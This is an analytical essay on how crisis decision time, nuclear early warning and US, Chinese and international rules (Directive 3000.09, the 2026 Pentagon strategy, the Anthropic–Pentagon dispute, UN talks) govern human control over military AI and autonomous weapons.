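The Cuban Missile Crisis shows how leaders can benefit from having a few days to make a decision. President Kennedy learned on 16 October 1962 that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. He and most of his advisers at first favoured an air strike. The Soviets did not know that the Americans had found the missiles, so Kennedy and his advisers could debate in secret for almost a week. The air force could not promise to destroy every missile, and some advisers thought a surprise attack would resemble Pearl Harbor. By 20 October Kennedy had chosen a naval blockade, which gave the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, time to back down. Kennedy later said that he and his advisers would probably have chosen less prudently if they had needed to act in the first 24 hours.

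An air strike might have started a nuclear war. Victor Yesin, then a young lieutenant with the Soviet missile forces in Cuba, later said that he and his colleagues had decided to launch their missiles if the Americans attacked from the air and there was time (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2012)). This is one officer's memory 47 years later, and the crews would have needed to fit the warheads first. Kennedy's advisers did not know of any such plan, and neither people nor software could have discovered it by reasoning on the first day.

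European governments had more time in 1914 but used it worse. Britain entered the First World War 37 days after the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand. Austria-Hungary spent the first 25 of those days preparing an ultimatum, then gave Serbia 48 hours to reply. On 28 July the German emperor, Wilhelm II, read Serbia's answer and thought it removed every reason for war. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia the same day.

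Military plans then left leaders with fewer choices. Russia ordered general mobilisation on 30 July. Germany planned to defeat France before Russia was ready, so every day of Russian preparation seemed to make waiting more dangerous. When Wilhelm asked on 1 August to send the army only against Russia, his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, replied that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men. Historians still disagree about how far these plans caused the war, because some leaders in Vienna and Berlin were willing to fight anyway.

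Extra days help only if leaders want to avoid war and their plans still allow them to change course. Waiting also gives an opponent time to prepare. While Kennedy's advisers talked, Soviet crews brought more missiles in Cuba closer to readiness. An automated plan that committed forces before leaders had finished deciding could recreate the problem of 1914 in much less time.

### Ways of buying time

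The most effective way to give leaders more time to decide is to have weapons that can survive a first strike. *Trump and the Nuclear Codes* points out that most American nuclear weapons are on submarines at sea, so the United States does not need to launch its land-based missiles quickly to deter an attack. Some strategists want to scrap those missiles, according to Reuters' *Nuclear strategists call for bold move* (2017). One Soviet military planning document assumed that only about 15 per cent of the country's mobile launchers would survive, but that they could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

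Weapons that survive an attack are not enough if nobody can order their use. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) warns that if the president died before acting, getting a valid order from a successor would be very difficult. Leaders would therefore need protected command posts and successors who could take over without delay. AI could make waiting harder if it helped an enemy find submarines. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites this fear but reports the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could defeat such searches.

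Direct communication can help resolve ambiguous events. Some of Kennedy and Khrushchev's messages took many hours to arrive in 1962, and the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963. But a hotline is useful only if officials use it fast enough. A false alarm in November 1979 lasted about six minutes, and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained about it five days later.

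Advance notice of a launch can prevent an alarm if it reaches the right people. In January 1995 Russian radar detected a Norwegian research rocket and apparently raised an alarm. Norway had announced the launch, but Podvig thinks the notice probably never reached the radar operators. Norway later changed its notification procedure.

Governments can also build delays into their procedures. The Soviet preliminary command let leaders respond to a warning without launching anything. Podvig thinks the general secretary almost certainly could not order a launch alone, so several officials would have had to agree. According to the Congressional Research Service (2018), US critics of prompt launch argue that a president who could not launch so quickly would have to wait for better information. Supporters argue that an enemy might be more willing to attack if it expected to destroy the land-based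 missiles before they could be launched. Russia's published doctrine has moved towards faster launch. Since 2020 it has allowed nuclear use after reliable data about incoming missiles, without waiting for an explosion, though Podvig doubts that this has become the preferred option.

Even cautious preparations can alarm the other side. After the 1980 false alarms, journalists asked whether Soviet officers might see American bombers starting their engines and begin preparations of their own. A Pentagon official could not rule it out. Delaying a decision is therefore safer when the steps taken in the meantime are hard to mistake for an attack.

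AI could give leaders more time to decide by checking warnings faster. If it cut the assessment of an alarm from ten minutes to two, a president who would have had three minutes to decide would have eleven. That benefit would disappear if the government responded by shortening the whole procedure, if its enemy deployed missiles that arrived eight minutes sooner, or if the software gave more false alarms.

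Such software would be most useful if it looked for evidence against an attack as well as for it. It could check whether the reported missiles appeared in the raw satellite data, whether anyone was running a training program, and whether another country had announced a launch. It should also show officers which of its sources are independent. Armed forces could test it by replaying the alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 alongside simulated attacks. They would also need to add new kinds of fault, because software that recognises only past mistakes might miss a new one.

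## Which decisions do governments reserve for people?

Governments have promised most clearly that people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. For other weapons, the main American rule requires room for human judgement but doesn't specify how much. States have discussed an international rule for more than ten years without agreeing on one. Most of these rules don't cover software that only advises commanders, even though its advice can influence larger decisions than any single weapon does.

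### The American rule on autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense first issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012. The latest public version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive doesn't define "appropriate". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats told the UN in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on where and how a weapon operates. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revised text for keeping the ambiguity. The phrase does not require a person to approve each shot. The directive also doesn't ban any particular weapon, as Pentagon official Michael Horowitz pointed out when it was released (Breaking Defense).

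The directive relies mainly on reviews. Three senior officials must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve it before forces use it. The officials check, among other things, that the weapon will finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended and that, if it can't, it will stop or request instructions. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews if there is an urgent military need.

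Some weapons don't need this senior approval. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt because a person selects its target. Supervised weapons that defend ships and bases against very fast or very numerous attacks, such as the Phalanx gun, are also exempt, provided they are used against objects and not people. In line with the time claim, this second exemption gives machines more freedom where people are too slow, but it covers only a narrow defensive task.

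It can be hard to tell whether a person has selected the target. The directive lets a person select a group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. In a hypothetical example from Just Security, a swarm of drones is sent after a formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. If the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, it is unclear whether the drones may hunt them one by one.

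Outsiders can check little of this because the reviews take place inside the Pentagon. In October 2026, a congressional watchdog reported that Pentagon AI projects, including weapons, do not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

### What changed in 2026

In January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War (2026). He wrote that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", and he wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. One project would develop AI agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The strategy encourages automation at both the operational and tactical levels and sets no level above which automation should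 stop.

The strategy also created a board that can waive requirements not set by law. Directive 3000.09 is a policy, so the board could in principle waive its requirements, though the strategy does not mention the directive, which has its own waiver procedure.

In June, President Trump ordered that the directive be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that. His order, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), requires AI systems to be controllable and holds commanders accountable for respecting civil liberties when they use these systems. The update was due by early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, but no new version appears to be public.

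The Pentagon has begun to reorganise around these weapons. In September, Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command, to be led by a four-star officer, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*. By December, its planners were working to short deadlines, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

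Congress may write firmer rules into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that a Senate committee finished on 10 June. The bill would specify that human judgement requires operators to be able to supervise a system, interrupt it and take manual control. The military would also have to record the data and logic behind each target selection and keep a central log of failures and near misses.

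Those records would make compliance much easier to check. After a mistaken shootdown, investigators could see what the software had measured and whether anyone had tried to stop it. However, the draft bill relies on the Pentagon's testing office to make sure systems work against a real enemy, and the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. The bill also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, so it aims to regulate autonomous weapons rather than prevent them.

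### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute in February 2026 was mainly about whether a company could limit how the military used its AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to drop restrictions on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. He accepted that the government makes military decisions and that autonomous weapons might one day be vital to national defence. But he objected that current AI models were not reliable enough to control such weapons.

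Pentagon officials said they did not want to use Claude for either purpose. But they wanted a contract that allowed every lawful use, and said that no company should dictate how the military operates. This position follows from the January strategy, in which Hegseth ordered "any lawful use" wording in AI contracts and called for models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. When the talks failed, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued.

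The two sides' stated intentions were closer than their contract terms. The difference in terms still mattered because no American law bans autonomous weapons in general. If the Pentagon approved such a weapon under Directive 3000.09, or relaxed the directive, controlling the weapon with Claude could become a "lawful use", but Anthropic's restriction would still have applied.

Each side had a reasonable concern. A commander cannot rely on a tool that its supplier might withdraw during a battle, and voters cannot remove a company's executives. But a developer may know more than its customer about how a model fails. Trump's June order favours the Pentagon's view. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or restrict an AI system that American forces depend on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy.

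### International rules

The broadest international commitment is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023. More than 50 countries have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. Unlike Directive 3000.09, it covers decision-support systems as well as weapons. Governments that endorse it agree to have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, to test systems, and to train people to understand the systems' limits and resist automation bias. The declaration is not legally binding and does not provide for inspections, so each government judges its own compliance.

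Efforts to agree binding rules have centred on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 member states. Its members act by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. At a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, they gave an expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to work on a text, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). They put off deciding whether that text would be binding.

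One campaign group counted 98 countries that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. Most participating governments argued that the laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind. Russia replied that existing law already covers such weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes a disagreement over a few words. A proposal at about 2 a.m. would have had states "negotiate" an instrument containing "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions had been dropped. Løvold supports a treaty and calls the result a setback, while the Swiss hosts called it a significant step forward. Løvold thinks governments that want binding rules will now have to pursue them elsewhere.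 They could do so without Russian or American consent, but the treaty would then not bind two of the most powerful armed forces.

Even a binding treaty would be hard to verify because, as Payne said, outsiders can't easily tell whether a weapon is under human control. Records of each engagement would be better evidence than an inspection of the weapon, but few governments would show them to an enemy during a war.

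### Nuclear weapons

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the first time the United States and China had said so together. The statement is a political commitment, with no agreed definition of human control and no way to check whether either country complies.

American law does not yet ban the use of AI in decisions to launch nuclear weapons. A defence act signed in December 2024 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. The Senate's 2027 draft would ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The Senate committee left out a proposal by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand to ban AI from nuclear targeting too.

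Trump's June order may have ended another safeguard, a ban on using AI to remove people from actions critical to the president's nuclear decisions. The order rescinded a 2024 memorandum by Biden "and associated guidance", which included the ban. The order also provides for a classified annex, so a secret replacement may exist.

Russia's published doctrine reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president but contains no commitment on AI. In 2024 an American official publicly urged Russia and China to match American, British and French commitments to human control. China did so in Xi's statement with Biden, but Russia has made no similar joint commitment. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on the dangers of AI in nuclear command systems. Russia and the United States were among the few countries that voted against it.

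The wording of these promises matters most when time is short. American policy in 2022 kept a person in the loop for actions critical to "informing" a nuclear decision as well as carrying it out. The statement by Biden and Xi mentions only the decision. If software assessed a warning, estimated the number of missiles and listed the options, a president who had three minutes to choose one would still satisfy the Biden-Xi statement. The false alarms of the Cold War showed that officers also need independent evidence so they can question the software's warning.

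| Rule | Who must follow it | Main level of war | What it requires | How others could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | US military | Tactical | Room for human judgement, and senior approval of some weapons | Congressional audits of internal reviews |
| Senate draft (2026) | US military, if Congress passes it | Tactical, plus nuclear launch | Means of stopping a system, and records of target selection | Audits of those records |
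| Political Declaration (2023) | Countries that endorse it | All | Testing, training and senior oversight | Only what governments publish |
| UN text on autonomous weapons | Undecided | Tactical | Undecided | Undecided |
| Biden–Xi statement (2024) | United States and China | Strategic | Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | No agreed method |

### China's view of AI in command

Chinese military writers expect what they call "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI supports operations in every domain, including command. China's leaders have a particular reason to want this help, because the Chinese military complains in its own publications of officers who can't judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions or make operational decisions. Software might compensate for some of these weaknesses.

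The Chinese Communist Party's control of the armed forces limits how much authority a machine could have. In 2024 the South China Morning Post reported that researchers at a Chinese military college had built an AI commander to play the supreme commander in large simulated wars. They confined it to the laboratory because only the party may command the armed forces. That reason would still apply if the machine became more skilful. But the experiment shows that Chinese researchers are studying automation at the highest level of command, whatever their leaders would permit in a real war.

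China's position in the UN talks would allow much automation in battle. In a 2022 paper, China proposed banning autonomous weapons with all five of these features: they are lethal, they operate without people throughout, nobody can stop them, they kill indiscriminately, and they change their own behaviour beyond what people expect. The ban would not cover a drone that hunts tanks by itself if its operator could recall it. Few armed forces would want a weapon that met all five conditions, so the ban would restrict China very little.

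### Software that advises

Directive 3000.09 covers only weapon systems, so it applies to a missile but not to a program that ranks 500 targets for a missile force. The missile counts as semi-autonomous if a person selects its target, no matter how much software has narrowed the choice beforehand. The strike on the school in Minab could therefore have complied with the directive, since officers had, as far as anyone knows, approved the coordinates.

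Commanders making such a decision must still obey the laws of war, whatever software they use, and they answer for the strikes they order. But these duties don't cover how a headquarters should test planning software or what records it should keep.

The gap is likely to grow as AI agents take on more staff work. According to Just Security, it is unclear how the Pentagon's definitions would classify systems that plan and carry out several steps of an operation. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, argue that such software already influences command by determining which data matter and which options a commander sees. They want military doctrine to specify where AI informs or speeds up a decision.

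A useful rule for advisory software would cover the options it discards as well as those it recommends. Suppose it considers 40 plans and shows a general three. If the other 37 include the only plan that avoids bombing a city, the general may never know it existed. A record of the discarded plans, with the reason for dropping each, would let another officer check the selection. The Senate's requirement to record the logic of target selection could serve as a model, but it would have to be extended to plans.

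### Defending a port

Proposals for dividing authority go further than current rules, because they cover whole operations. An invented example helps to compare them. A commander has orders to defend a port that handles most of a country's ammunition imports, and three decisions arise:

- Forty drones will arrive within four minutes, and the defenders must shoot them down.
- Air-defence batteries could move to the port from a nearby town, which would leave the town exposed.
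- A ship offshore seems to be guiding the drones, but it belongs to a nuclear power that has not entered the war.

Directive 3000.09 doesn't require senior review for supervised guns that fire at the drones, but it does for a weapon that selects and attacks the crewed ship on its own. The directive doesn't cover software that recommends moving the batteries, although that advice could lead to more deaths than either weapon.

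**Centaurs and minotaurs.** Barry, Metcalf and Wilcox, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, call a human-led team a centaur and a machine-led team a minotaur. Amazon's warehouses, where workers follow an algorithm's instructions, are an example of the latter. The three want centaurs at the strategic level but think minotaurs may be appropriate below it. In a later article for the institute, Barry and Wilcox are stricter, allowing minotaurs at the lower levels "only by deliberate fiat".

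Senior leaders would decide how much the port is worth, with advice from a machine. They could then authorise software to match guns to drones and tell the crews where to go, and they could withdraw that authority. Barry and Wilcox see the greatest danger at the operational level, in the headquarters that would decide whether to move the batteries, because staff who are short of people or experience in a crisis often find it easier to edit a plan than to create one. Barry and Wilcox would let reliable software calculate travel times, fuel and ammunition while planners work out the options themselves.

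The main weakness of dividing authority by level is that a tactical decision can have strategic consequences. Attacking the ship is a tactical act, so a machine-led team might be given that decision along with other tactical ones, even though the attack could bring a nuclear power into the war. Someone would have to notice this beforehand and exclude the ship from the team's targets.

*Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power* (Annett, 2026) proposes that a person's role should shift with the pace, uncertainty and risk of escalation. Annett, a researcher at the US National Defense University, adds a third position, "near the loop", to the usual two. A person near the loop shapes how the machine frames a problem and which thresholds it uses.

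The port's commander would start near the loop, setting the conditions for treating an object as a threat. If one drone appeared, an officer in the loop would approve the shot. If forty appeared in four minutes, the officer would have only six seconds for each, and would move onto the loop to watch for mistakes. Any attack on the ship would again need approval from a person in the loop.

This approach handles the ship better, but the pace of an attack can favour automation when the risk of escalation favours human judgement. If the ship fired a missile at the port, the guns would have seconds to respond, while a strike on the ship could widen the war. A rule could let the guns destroy the missile automatically but leave any attack on the ship to a named senior officer. The crew would also have to know at all times whether the guns needed approval to fire, because an officer who wrongly believed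 that they were waiting for it might see no need to stop them.

Under **human command with machine control**, a commander states the task and its limits, software works out which of the available forces should do what, and the commander chooses among the software's proposals. Bryan Clark, Dan Patt and Harrison Schramm of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank, developed this idea in a 2020 study of what they called mosaic warfare.

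The port's commander might order the software to hold the port for seven days, keep at least two batteries at the town and leave the ship alone. This kind of order suits the decision about the batteries, which involves many units and allows time to look at a plan. But an incomplete order is dangerous. If the commander forgot to mention the town, a human deputy would probably ask about it, while the software could propose removing all of the town's batteries because nothing in the order gave the town any value.

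| Proposal | Who sets the limits | Who acts | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur above, minotaur below | Senior leaders, who choose which tasks a machine may lead | Software directs the guns and crews | The leader who gave the machine authority |
| Authority that shifts | The commander, who sets thresholds before the attack | Guns fire at the drones, and a person decides about the ship | The officer supervising the guns |
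| Human command with machine control | The commander, through the order | Software assigns forces, which carry out the chosen plan | The commander, by changing the order |

The last column is partly an inference, because these writers say more about who leads than about how someone would halt an operation. In each case the person needs a working link to the guns. If jamming cuts that link, a gun that stops firing leaves the port open to the remaining drones, while one that continues may hit a rescue helicopter. The commander has to choose between those risks before the attack. One option is to let a gun that loses its link keep firing only at fast objects heading for the docks.
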